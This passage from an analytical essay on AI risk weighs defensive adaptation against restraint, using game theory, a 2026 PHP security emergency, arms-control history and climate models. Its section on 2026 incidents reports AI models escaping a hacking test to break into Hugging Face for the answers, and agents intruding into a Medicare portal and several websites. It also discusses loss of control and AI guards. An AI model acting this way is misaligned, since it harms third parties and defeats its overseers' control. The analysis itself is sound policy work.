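Kunreuther and Heal assume that a second attack adds nothing to the damage done by the first, so in 30 percent of the cases where the defence blocks a direct attack, the hospital still suffers the loss through its partner. The most it will pay for the defence falls from 10 to 7. In general, if *p* is the chance of a direct loss, *q* the chance of a loss through the partner and *L* the size of the loss, the hospital will pay up to *pL* if its partner is defended and *pL*(1 − *q*) if not.

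If the defence costs 8 and the partner is in the same position, their expected costs are:

| | Partner buys | Partner does not buy |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital buys** | Hospital 8, partner 8 | Hospital 38, partner 10 |
| **Hospital does not buy** | Hospital 10, partner 38 | Hospital 37, partner 37 |

Buying leaves the hospital 2 better off if its partner also buys and 1 worse off if its partner doesn't. As in a stag hunt, it is an equilibrium for both to buy and also for neither to. But the hospital does better to buy once it is more than one-third confident that its partner will, whereas the AI developers needed two-thirds confidence.

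At other prices, the problem can disappear or become harder:

| Cost of the defence | What the two hospitals do |
|---|---|
| Below 7 | Both buy, whatever they expect of each other |
| 7 to 10 | Both buy or neither does, depending on what they expect |
| 10 to 37 | Neither buys, though both would be better off if both did |
| Above 37 | Neither buys, and the defence isn't worth its price |

When the defence costs between 10 and 37, the hospitals are in a prisoner's dilemma. At a price of 20, each would be 17 better off if both bought it, but neither has a reason to. The size of this range depends on how easily attacks spread. If the risk through an undefended partner were 5 percent instead of 30, the dilemma would arise only at prices between 10 and 14.5.

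The assumption that a second attack does no further harm also matters. It suits a plane, which a bomb can destroy only once, or patient records that thieves have already published. It is less suited to an attack that closes operating theatres for a week, because two closures are worse than one. If losses added up, the hospital would pay up to 10 whatever its partner did. The prisoner's dilemma would remain, because each hospital would still ignore the harm it passes on.

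Larger networks weaken the incentive to defend, because a computer virus can copy itself to every machine it reaches, whereas a bomb explodes only once. With ten undefended partners, each carrying a 30 percent risk, the hospital would pay only about 0.28 for its own defence.

### How a few buyers can tip the rest

Some partners matter much more than others. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, work out when a change by some parties will lead others to follow. Suppose five small hospitals share two large software suppliers. Each undefended supplier exposes every hospital to a 20 percent risk, and each undefended hospital exposes the other four to a 5 percent risk.

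| Who else has a defence | Most a hospital will pay |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.2 |
| The other four hospitals | 6.4 |
| Both suppliers | 8.1 |
| Everybody | 10 |

At a price of 8, defending the two suppliers is enough to make all five hospitals buy, whereas defending four of the hospitals doesn't persuade the fifth. A government with a limited budget should therefore start with the suppliers. Heal and Kunreuther's general model, also called *Interdependent Security*, shows that the smallest group able to tip everyone else is also the cheapest to use.

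The subsidy can be small. With the two hospitals and a defence costing 8, paying one hospital slightly more than 1 makes it buy regardless of what its partner does, and the partner then buys at full price. Kunreuther and Heal also suggest that an industry association could require its members to refuse business from anyone who doesn't meet a security standard. A hospital could similarly disconnect partners that fail a security check.

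Making organisations pay for the harm they pass on would work in theory, but it requires tracing the harm to its source. Investigators needed many months to trace the Lockerbie bag, and an intrusion through several networks can also be difficult to trace. Insurance can help if one insurer covers both hospitals, since it gains when both are safe, an incentive that separate insurers lack.

### Whose effort counts

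Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* examines who does the work when many people share responsibility for a system. His three cases (total effort, weakest link and best effort) match Hirshleifer's rules for public goods. Under total effort or best effort, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does the work, and the others free-ride. Under the weakest-link rule, the party with the least to gain sets the level of reliability for everybody.

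Real defences often involve more than one of these rules:

| Defence | Rule that fits best | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a software patch | Best effort | One good repair serves every user |
| Installing patches across a shared network | Weakest link | An intruder can enter through the one machine that lacks the patch |
| Sharing reports of new threats | Total effort | Each report may reveal an attack that others missed |
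| Screening DNA orders | Weakest link | A buyer whom one company refuses can try another |
| Inventing a vaccine | Best effort | Everyone can use the best one |
| Vaccinating a population | Total effort | Each vaccinated person slows the disease a little |

Vaccination differs from the hospital example because each person has less reason to be vaccinated when everyone else is. Kunreuther and Heal find that voluntary vaccination does not reach everyone if people can catch the disease only from one another. Threat reports have a different problem, because a bank that reports an attack helps other banks prevent the next one but may alarm its own customers.

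Research on defence is especially easy to underfund. Suppose a repair to a widely used program costs $500 and saves each of 1,000 companies $1. Together the companies would save $1,000, but none will pay $500 to save $1. If one giant company would save $600, it would pay for the repair and the rest would get it free. Whether the repair gets made therefore depends on whether such a company exists, which has little to do with the repair's total value.

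### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a free programming language used by about 70 percent of websites. A small group of volunteers and contractors looks after its security, as Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer found the first signs of a serious flaw in 2024, after a publicly funded audit. If a request used up PHP's memory at the wrong moment, the software could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. Nobody yet knew how to use this in an attack. The team considered several repairs, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure"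 and also blames a lack of staff.

On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported that an attacker could use the flaw to run code on a server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the firm Wiz reported another method of attack 13 days later. Calif had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help identify one of the flaws, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Flaws Prompt Precautionary Shutdowns Across European Public Services* (2026). Since several teams found the same problem so quickly, attackers with similar tools could probably have found it too.

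The foundation made the repair its top priority, and the release also fixed a second, related flaw. According to Whittaker (2026) in *PHP had a rough week for security*, the foundation worked secretly with the largest web hosts so they could protect their servers before the public release. On 20 October, two days before the planned release date, the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online. The foundation released the patches the next day, 71 days after Calif's report.

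Keeping such a secret is a weakest-link task, because anyone who knows it can leak it. If 100 people know the secret and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance that nobody leaks it is only 37 percent.

The leak did not include the technical details. CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026) told European organisations to prepare to patch immediately, or to consider disconnecting public-facing applications if they couldn't. EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) reports that a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared packages that operators could install. Operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

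Many operators suspended services before the patch was available. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution (Dowling 2026, *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped*), and Japanese banks and airlines also suspended services. These operators could protect themselves without anyone's permission, but until the patch arrived, their main option was to stop serving the public.

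Amazon had seen the first attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the release. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, gives figures from Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites:

| Period | Attempted attacks Cloudflare saw |
|---|---|
| The 10 hours before the announcement | Thousands |
| The first 45 minutes after it | Tens of thousands |
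| Within two hours | Hundreds of thousands |
| By the next day | Millions |

Publishing a fix also shows attackers where to look. German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen no successful attack by 22 October, though Germany's cyber agency had expected attackers to move much faster. Five days later, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) reported that some attacks had succeeded.

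Accounts of the damage differ. On 30 October Whittaker wrote that the web had largely avoided a wave of mass hacking, while the headline of Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) describes an exploit that "ravages servers". Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. Whittaker credits both luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit, and the early work with large hosts, but one emergency can't show which mattered more.

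The emergency repair was also incomplete. In November PHP patched seven more critical flaws, including one that the October fix had not fully removed, as Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

The case fits Varian's account of free riding. Whittaker notes that large technology companies don't pay their share for software they depend on, and that bug reports are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same. Between July and mid-October, the PHP team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. AI reduces the work of searching for flaws, but people still decide what to do about each report and work on every patch.

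Outside money did help. A German public agency paid for the 2024 audit, and an OpenAI programme brought in Calif. The sponsors did not need a treaty, but the sites that benefited had little control over whether a sponsor would appear.

### Who gets protected last

Giving PHP's largest hosts early help protected many sites quickly, but it left many small operators to learn of the flaws at the same time as attackers. The release repaired versions 8.2 to 8.5, but CERT-EU warned that the flaws could affect every version since PHP 5, which came out in 2004. Arghire (2026) points out in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that many servers run outdated versions. Their owners, who often have the least money and technical help, may have to upgrade the whole website before they can use the repair.

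Whole countries can be in the same position. Bernardi and colleagues note that adaptation depends on institutions that can solve collective problems, and on organisations with the money and skills to respond. A country can easily copy a software patch from another, but it needs engineers and spare parts to restart a hacked power grid, and clinics and laboratories to stop an epidemic.

Covid vaccines are a warning that developing a defence doesn't ensure it reaches everyone. A few companies developed the vaccines in less than a year, which was a best-effort success. But by the end of 2021, a year after richer countries began vaccinating, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

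Rich countries have a selfish reason to help, because an epidemic that begins elsewhere can reach them, and criminals can attack them from hijacked computers abroad. But each rich country would prefer another to pay. A home country's ability to cope with the consequences of a model's release doesn't by itself show that a developer can safely publish it, because publishing also makes the model available in countries with weaker defences.

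### Defences that frighten rivals

Some of the steps a state takes to defend itself make other states less safe. Those states respond in kind, and the first state may end up no safer than before. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this problem, known as the security dilemma, in a 1978 article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*.

Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when states cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones and the offence-defence balance favours attack, meaning that an attack takes less effort than stopping it. When defence is easier and recognisable, states can protect themselves without alarming others.

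The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile shields in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 because a shield can also help its owner attack first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and one side builds a shield that can stop 100. If the rival launches everything, 900 missiles get through, so the shield makes little difference. But if the shield's owner strikes first and destroys 900 of the rival's missiles, it can stop the remaining 100. The rival therefore has a reason to build more missiles, or to fire early in a crisis.

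The treaty banned nationwide shields. It allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site.

The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, saying it needed protection from countries with small missile forces. The next day Russia declared itself free of START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. No all-out arms race followed. A few weeks before the withdrawal, the two governments had signed a treaty to reduce their deployed warheads, and in 2010 they agreed on further cuts.

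The longer-term effects look worse. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defences and blamed the American withdrawal. The United States then had 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, far too few to stop a Russian attack, but Russia could not be sure how many more the Americans would build. China has also enlarged its nuclear forces, and many analysts think American missile defence is one reason. Both countries had other motives, and one of the Russian weapons grew out of Soviet-era work, so the withdrawal may have strengthened the case for these programmes without causing them.

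Defences against AI range from plainly harmless to openly threatening:

| Defence | What a rival might fear |
|---|---|
| Backups, manual controls and staff training | Very little, since they are no use in an attack |
| Published software repairs | Little, since they protect the rival's servers too, though attackers can study them |
| AI that finds software flaws | That its owner will keep some flaws secret and exploit them |
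| Research on engineered viruses | That work on a vaccine will also produce a weapon |
| Heavily protected data centres | That it could no longer stop a breakout by sabotage |

How a country uses a defence can matter as much as the technology. Filtering the air in every school protects against many diseases and looks harmless. Secretly vaccinating soldiers against one unusual disease would worry other countries, as a missile shield would, because it could let the army use that disease as a weapon without harming its own soldiers.

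The same applies to AI that finds software flaws. A rival can see published repairs, but not how many flaws a government has found and kept secret. The PHP patches were available to Chinese servers as well as American ones. Releasing a powerful model only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, gives defenders a head start, but a rival has to guess how else those organisations might use it.

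### A weaker premise

Some defensive work benefits whoever does it, whatever others do, though less than originally assumed. Much of the rest needs a few partners, a willing sponsor or a national law, but not the consent of rivals.

The weaker premise still supports the conclusion that adaptation usually needs less coordination than restraint. A hospital can write security requirements into its contracts, and a government can subsidise suppliers or fine careless ones. Nobody has similar authority over both the United States and China. The conclusion does not hold for worldwide DNA screening or for defences that can also serve as weapons. For those, governments may need agreements and inspections much like those that make restraint difficult.

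## Which dangers defence can absorb

A defence that stops 97 of every 100 attacks is excellent against ordinary hacking. It prevents about 97 percent of the damage, and the victims of the other three attacks can restore their systems. The same defence would be far too weak against a virus that could kill billions of people after a single release. If ten groups each made one attempt, there would be a 26 percent chance that at least one succeeded, and with fifty groups the chance would be 78 percent. Adaptation may be easier to coordinate than restraint, but whether it is enough depends largely on how much harm a single failure would do and whether people could recover from it.

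| Danger | What defence has to do | How quickly | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Repair flaws, contain intruders and restore systems | Before attackers get the same tools, perhaps within months | Victims can usually recover, though a long power cut could kill many people |
| Engineered disease | Stop people from making it, or detect it and slow its spread | Within days or weeks of its release | It keeps spreading, and the toll depends on the germ |
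| Loss of control over AI | Detect, contain and shut down a system that may resist | Before the system can spread or disable its overseers | There may be no second attempt |
| One state's decisive military advantage | Keep the ability to retaliate | Before the leader turns better AI into weapons | The loser may never be able to rebuild its defences |

### How the balance changes as both sides invest

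Analysts often express the offence-defence balance as a ratio. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome defences that cost $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that this ratio can change when both sides spend more. A wall along half of a border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, because the attacker can go round it. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

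Their model of software is similar. A program has N undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and repairs D. On average, the attacker is left with A × (1 − D/N) usable flaws. The middle column below shows the result for a program with 100 flaws when both sides search equally hard. The right-hand column is otherwise the same but assumes the defender repairs only 40 percent of the flaws it finds.

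| Flaws each side finds | Left for the attacker if the defender repairs all it finds | Left if the defender repairs 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 40 |
| 90 | 9 | 58 |
| 100 | 0 | 60 |

In the original model, better search tools help the attacker until each side finds half of the flaws, and then help the defender. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later the defender finds so many that few are known only to the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern where an attacker has a limited number of openings and the defender wins wherever both sides cover the same one. They find it in ground invasions too, and think it may apply to drone swarms but probably not to missile defence.

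If the defender repairs half or less of what it finds, every improvement in search tools helps the attacker. This is a serious problem for open-source software, since Project Glasswing found flaws there much faster than volunteers repaired them. The model also assumes that programmers add no new flaws in the meantime.

Another of its assumptions may be too pessimistic. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender's repairs fix more of the flaws the attacker has found. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools may find the same flaws more often than human searchers do. The PHP emergency fits this idea, because Calif and OpenAI reported the same root cause on the same day.

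### Cyberattack

Defence has its best record in cybersecurity. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recall that early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage and that 15-year-olds could take major shopping sites offline. Defenders responded with automated testing, better patching and payments to people who reported flaws, and nobody had to restrict access to computers. Tools that search for flaws on a superhuman scale have been free for years, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems.

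Kapoor and Narayanan concede that this transition was painful and that the next may be too. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at particular risk. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that there are already more vulnerabilities than attackers can exploit. A poorly secured school may therefore have escaped attack so far only because hackers were busy elsewhere. AI that automated the hackers' work would end that protection, even if it never discovered a new kind of flaw.

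Attackers can gain in some parts of the economy while defenders gain in others, so a single verdict on who is ahead means little. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that, whoever is ahead, the goal is to find technologies and policies that push the balance further towards defence.

### Engineered disease

Speed matters more against disease, because each infection can cause more infections. Suppose 100 people catch a new virus, cases double every week, and a vaccine takes 100 days. By then there would be about 2 million cases. If air filters, masks and isolation slowed the doubling time to two weeks, there would be about 14,000.

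This also shows why general defences are valuable. Each vaccine covers one germ, and somebody might design any of an enormous number of germs, so defenders can't prepare every vaccine in advance. Air filters don't have to be matched to a particular germ, and a country could eventually install them in most of its crowded buildings.

Defenders can also act before a release. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skills, and Kapoor and Narayanan would make each of these harder to obtain. Governments could track dangerous materials, for example, and pay trusted experts to look for ways around the controls. These measures would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

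There is little evidence on whether this would be enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. The repaired DNA screening software shows that defenders can keep up at one step of the chain, at least in computer tests. Nobody has tested the whole chain against a determined attacker with a capable model, and a failure in the real world could cause the worst pandemic in history.

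### Inventions that no defence can meet

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom imagines that nuclear bombs had been easy to make from glass, a metal object and a battery. Secrecy would eventually have failed, and no government could have confiscated all the glass and metal. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been beneficial and some harmful, but none has been black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

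Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no one can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

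Much of the danger comes from the variety of people's motives. Suppose one person in a million would use such a weapon if they could. If 10,000 people have the means, there is a 1 percent chance that at least one of them would use it. If a million people have the means, the chance is 63 percent, and with ten million it is almost certain. A weapon could be harder to make than the imaginary bomb and still pose this danger. Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years if five semi-skilled people working for a year could make a germ that killed billions.

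Under Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, a period of vulnerability ends when people find an affordable way to prevent the damage. But Bostrom sees no guarantee that such protection exists for every weapon, and he suggests that it may not exist for nuclear weapons. Without it, the world stays vulnerable permanently. The hypothesis therefore assumes that some future weapon will spread before any adequate protection does. Bostrom regards this as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

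If he is right, neither hospital backups nor a treaty among a few AI developers would protect the world against every such weapon. A general solution would require governments to watch everyone in real time, which could itself be dangerous. He thinks halting all technological development is unrealistic and would be catastrophic. Narrower measures could still reduce particular risks. For instance, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA for everyone, so that laboratories would not own the machines themselves.

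### One state's decisive military advantage

A weapon that only a few governments have can also devastate the world if they have a strong reason to use it. Bostrom calls one version of this danger "safe first strike". During the Cold War, submarines made a surprise nuclear attack unattractive because the attacker could not find them all, and the surviving submarines would retaliate. If a new technology had revealed the submarines' locations, each side would have had a reason to strike first.

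A nuclear-armed state can protect its ability to retaliate without anyone's consent. Nobody has shown that a rival's AI can destroy that ability, and Fearon's argument about nuclear arsenals gives good reasons to doubt that it will be able to soon. But if AI cut weapons development to months, a defence such as a new class of submarine, which takes many years to build, could arrive too late. A state without nuclear weapons has to rely on an ally's.

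Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern describes what happens when both sides invest more, so it offers little reassurance about a decisive advantage, which arises when one side invests much more than the other. In the software example, if the attacker finds 90 flaws and the defender finds and repairs 30, the attacker is left with 63, compared with 25 when both find 50.

### Loss of control, and the incidents of 2026

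In a loss of control, an AI system pursues aims its operators didn't intend, and they can't stop it. Defence by saturation works only if defenders can find the openings the attacker can find. People overseeing a system more capable than they are might miss some openings however hard they looked.

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence about which dangers defence can absorb. During an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack, the models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) reports that its security team noticed the unusual activity, while Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems. The models had also got into accounts on four other services.

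Other incidents took much longer to come to light. On 19 June an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and obtained non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed:

- By 12 August, OpenAI had found the incident in a review of billions of past test and training runs.
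- On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed the agency that runs Medicare. It said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records.
- The agency noticed the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email.

*OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits to a small German wiki over three months. The research laboratory Transluce then identified further targets, including Data USA, a free source of public statistics, and the University of New Mexico's digital library. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) explains that these agents were doing ordinary data searches and tried hacking when public pages did not have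 the data they were looking for. Transluce found strong evidence of such activity as early as March, and some from mid-September, after OpenAI announced stricter controls in August.

None of the affected organisations had agreed to take part in OpenAI's work or would have been party to a restraint regime among frontier developers, and other developers' caution would not have protected them. OpenAI benefited from its tests, but some of the harm fell on an Australian agency and a German website. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore spend too little on containment, much as a hospital ignores the risk it passes to its partners. An agreement or a law could at least require developers to tell victims as soon as they discover a breach, which would have given the Australian agency about four more weeks to repair its portal.

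The known damage was small enough for the victims to absorb. Hugging Face had begun to contain and investigate the attack with open-source models, which is particularly encouraging because one of the attacking models was a research prototype more capable than OpenAI's released ones. But the attacking models were pursuing a narrow goal, and OpenAI describes them as "hyperfocused" on the test. We can learn much less from the episode about a system that tries to hide or to survive being shut down.

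### Resilience first, or slower development

Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in defence comes from their wider view of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its largest effects to take decades. They reject the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence and argue that policies designed for one would make matters much worse if it never came, for example by concentrating power.

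In the later essay, they call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that have not happened, restricts people who did not cause them, or bypasses the normal legislative process. They point to America's attempt to control encryption software in the 1990s, when officials restricted its export, sought guaranteed access to private messages and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer. The government later abandoned most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of secure online commerce.

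They also think controls on access to AI are brittle. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on enriched uranium, which is hard to make, but the methods for building AI are widely known. A single discovery that made training cheaper could defeat the controls, and a society that had relied on them would be unprepared. Resilience spreads protection among many defences, so no single failure does as much damage.

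In the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues for the ability to slow AI development because developers need time at each stage to make sure that the next generation of AI won't destroy humanity. If they don't get enough time, nobody will be left to improve the defences. He writes that people who accept that this could happen but reject restraint in every case are in effect saying that "our plan is to die".

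He would let development proceed in stages, each with its own safety standards, rather than halt it indefinitely, and would keep weighing the benefits of further delay against the harms. About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1 percent. Even if safe superintelligence would end both, he calculates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower figure applies to someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival, and the higher one to someone who cares mainly about people alive today. He thinks the first few years of delay would easily pass this test, though decades might not. If engineered diseases became more likely in the meantime, delay would have to reduce AI risk by more to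 be worthwhile.

Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants many years of slowdown. He doesn't believe that researchers will know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI within a year or two, even if AI helps with the research. He thinks the main goal of policy should be to ensure that nobody builds an AI capable of ending humanity before researchers have that knowledge.

Toner's distinction between controlling a fixed capability and controlling the frontier explains part of this dispute. Kapoor and Narayanan are mainly writing about the first and Carlsmith about the second. As long as training the best models requires so many chips, chips are a physical bottleneck at the frontier, of the kind Kapoor and Narayanan say AI lacks.

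### What each side has to assume

If AI advances slowly, developers may get the extra years of safety research without any agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest evidence for slow change is that companies take a long time to reorganise around a new technology. They acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for this. A developer using an unreleased model in its own laboratory doesn't have to wait either, and the Hugging Face attack began in such a laboratory. Their expectation of gradual progress also looks weaker at the frontier than it did in 2025, because AI is now helping to build its successors. Slow adoption could still protect jobs and institutions from sudden disruption, but it gives little protection against a dangerous system that nobody has released.

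Defenders also have to be able to learn from failures, as they did with internet worms, and to do that they must notice the failures in time. The 2026 incidents partly support the assumption that they can. OpenAI disabled the prototype, tightened its controls and searched its records for earlier cases. But it had missed the Medicare breach for weeks, and Transluce's September findings suggest that the new controls may not have worked fully.

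Carlsmith and Lifland have to assume that a later failure could be much worse than these, and that the small failures won't teach developers how to prevent it. That is plausible, because a more capable system might behave well until it was in a position to resist correction. No incident so far has been of this kind, so their case depends on reasoning about future systems. Waiting for direct evidence would be reckless unless the first clear case were likely to be survivable.

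Adaptation could also cover loss of control if trustworthy AI systems could guard against untrustworthy ones. Hugging Face's defence is a small example. The guards would need to be nearly as capable as the systems they watched, or have some other advantage, such as control of the computers. Their flaws would also need to be independent. If ten guards each have an independent 10 percent chance of a hidden flaw, the chance that all ten are flawed is one in ten billion. If they share any flaw because one company trained them all the same way, the chance is 10 percent.

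Somebody would have to build the first trustworthy AI guards before the dangerous systems arrived. Carlsmith hopes that AI can do much of the alignment research, but he notes that any AI doing this work must be safe enough, and that even a fast automated researcher needs time. If there isn't enough time, the defence depends on somebody slowing frontier AI development.

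## How each route changes the prospects of the other

Restraint can help adaptation by giving defenders time, but good defences might persuade a government that it doesn't need limits on AI development. Which effect is stronger depends on which defences a country builds and when. People who describe the two routes as competing assume it is the second.

### How defences can weaken restraint

Suppose a country expects AI to do it 100 units of damage, and a restraint regime would prevent all of it but impose a burden of 30 units on the country. It gains 70 by joining. If it first builds defences that remove 80 percent of the damage, the regime would prevent only the remaining 20, and the country would lose 10 by joining. Staying out is reasonable if the defences took few resources to build and the estimate of 100 was right. But if the estimate left out a danger that the defences don't address,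 such as loss of control over AI, the country would be turning down its only protection against that danger.

Environmental campaigners had the same worry about adapting to climate change. In *Adaptation technology and free-riding incentives in international environmental agreements*, Benchekroun, Marrouch and Ray Chaudhuri quote a 2010 *Economist* article on why campaigners disliked talk of adaptation: "the more people thought about it, the less motivated they would be" to push for lower emissions.

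An experiment gives this fear little support. In *Treatment effects of Climate Change risk on mitigation and adaptation behaviour* (2012), players could contribute to mitigation, which affected their whole group's risk of disaster. Some players faced a small disaster and others a large one, but the size of the disaster made no significant difference to how much they mitigated. However, they played only once, and no industry lobbied them to believe that their defences were good enough.

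Restraint and adaptation can also compete for money and attention. Money is probably the smaller problem, because a hospital's budget for backups would not otherwise pay for inspectors in China. Attention is more limited, since a legislature with time for one AI bill has to choose between the two, and passing an easy measure can let politicians say they have dealt with the problem. The consensus on safe deployment before the Shenzhen summit might have weakened talks about limits in this way, though there is no evidence that it did.

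### How each can help the other

A country with good defences loses less if its rival breaks an agreement, so it can accept the risk of signing one. The two routes also share tools. If a test shows that a model can help novices make a virus, laboratories learn what to guard against and negotiators learn where a limit might go. A developer that pauses training can use its spare chips and engineers to find and repair software flaws.

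Restraint gives defenders more time only if it covers the developers whose models attackers use. Suppose attackers rely on open models, which trail the frontier by seven months. If the leading companies pause for three months just before they reach a new hacking capability, and the developers of open models carry on independently, attackers get the capability on the same date as they would have without the pause. Defenders then have only four months to use it before attackers do, instead of seven. If every developer pauses for three months, defenders keep the seven months and gain three more to prepare.

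This creates a conflict between the routes. Defenders may do best against hackers if a leading company builds a powerful model on schedule and gives it to them before anyone else, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. But they need the company to delay building that model to protect against loss of control.

### What defences do to break-even confidence

In the stag hunt, joint restraint scores 4, racing alone 3, joint racing 2 and restraining alone 0, and each developer needs two-thirds confidence in the other. If we call those scores R, T, P and S, break-even confidence is

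(P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))

A developer loses P − S by restraining itself when its rival races, and R − T by racing when its rival restrains itself. A defence makes restraint easier if it reduces P − S or increases R − T.

| What the defence improves | Scores that change | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 2/3 |
| The position of a developer that restrains itself while its rival races | 0 becomes 1 | 1/2 |
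| The outcome when both race | 2 becomes 3 | 3/4 |
| Both of these equally | 0 becomes 1, 2 becomes 3 | 2/3 |
| Every outcome in which anybody races | 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 2.5, 3 becomes 3.5 | 4/5 |

A secure ability to retaliate mainly helps a state that has fallen behind, because it limits what a rival can do with its lead. This makes restraint less risky. A hotline that stops incidents between two racing states from escalating mainly makes the race safer, so each state needs more confidence before it will stop racing.

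The last row describes defences that reduce the harm from dangerous AI whoever builds it, such as emergency plans or fast vaccine production. These are among the most attractive defences, but they raise break-even confidence the most because they also make racing alone less dangerous. If they were worth a full point, racing alone would score 4, the same as joint restraint, and a developer would have to be certain that its rival would show restraint for the two options to be equally attractive. With slightly better defences, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Developers that were already racing would be better off, but two that had been restraining themselves could drop from a score of 4 to about 3.

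Defences do less to encourage restraint when the game is already a prisoner's dilemma. If racing alone scores 5, defences that raise the score for restraining alone from 0 to 1 still leave racing the better choice, whatever the rival does.

### What the climate models found

Economists have studied a similar choice in climate policy in more detail. A country can cut its emissions, which benefits everyone, or adapt to warming, which benefits only itself. Economists' models treat an agreement to cut emissions as stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Models that leave out adaptation usually predict that only a few countries will sign, or that many will sign an agreement that achieves little.

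In Barrett's *Dikes versus Windmills* (2021), each country makes two yes-or-no choices: whether to cut emissions and whether to adapt. A 2008 version of his model includes poor countries that cannot adapt. According to the summary of that version in Borrero and Rubio's *An Adaptation-Mitigation Game* (2021), being able to adapt improves the prospects for an agreement, but a numerical example suggests that the improvement is limited when countries have a lot to gain from cooperating.

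Benchekroun and colleagues model identical countries that choose how much to emit and adapt. If world emissions are *E* and a country adapts by an amount *a*, its damage is ω*E*²/2 − *aE*, and adapting costs it *ca*²/2. The country minimizes the sum of the two by setting *a* to *E*/*c*, which brings the sum to (ω − 1/*c*)*E*²/2. Cheaper adaptation therefore has the same effect as a less harmful pollutant.

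The table applies the model to three countries. Each gains *e* − *e*²/2 from its own emissions *e*, ω is 1.5, and *c* falls from 2 to 1.

| | Expensive adaptation | Adaptation at half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| What a country gains by leaving a full agreement | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| What each country gains if all three cooperate rather than none | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| World emissions under a full agreement | 0.30 | 0.55 |

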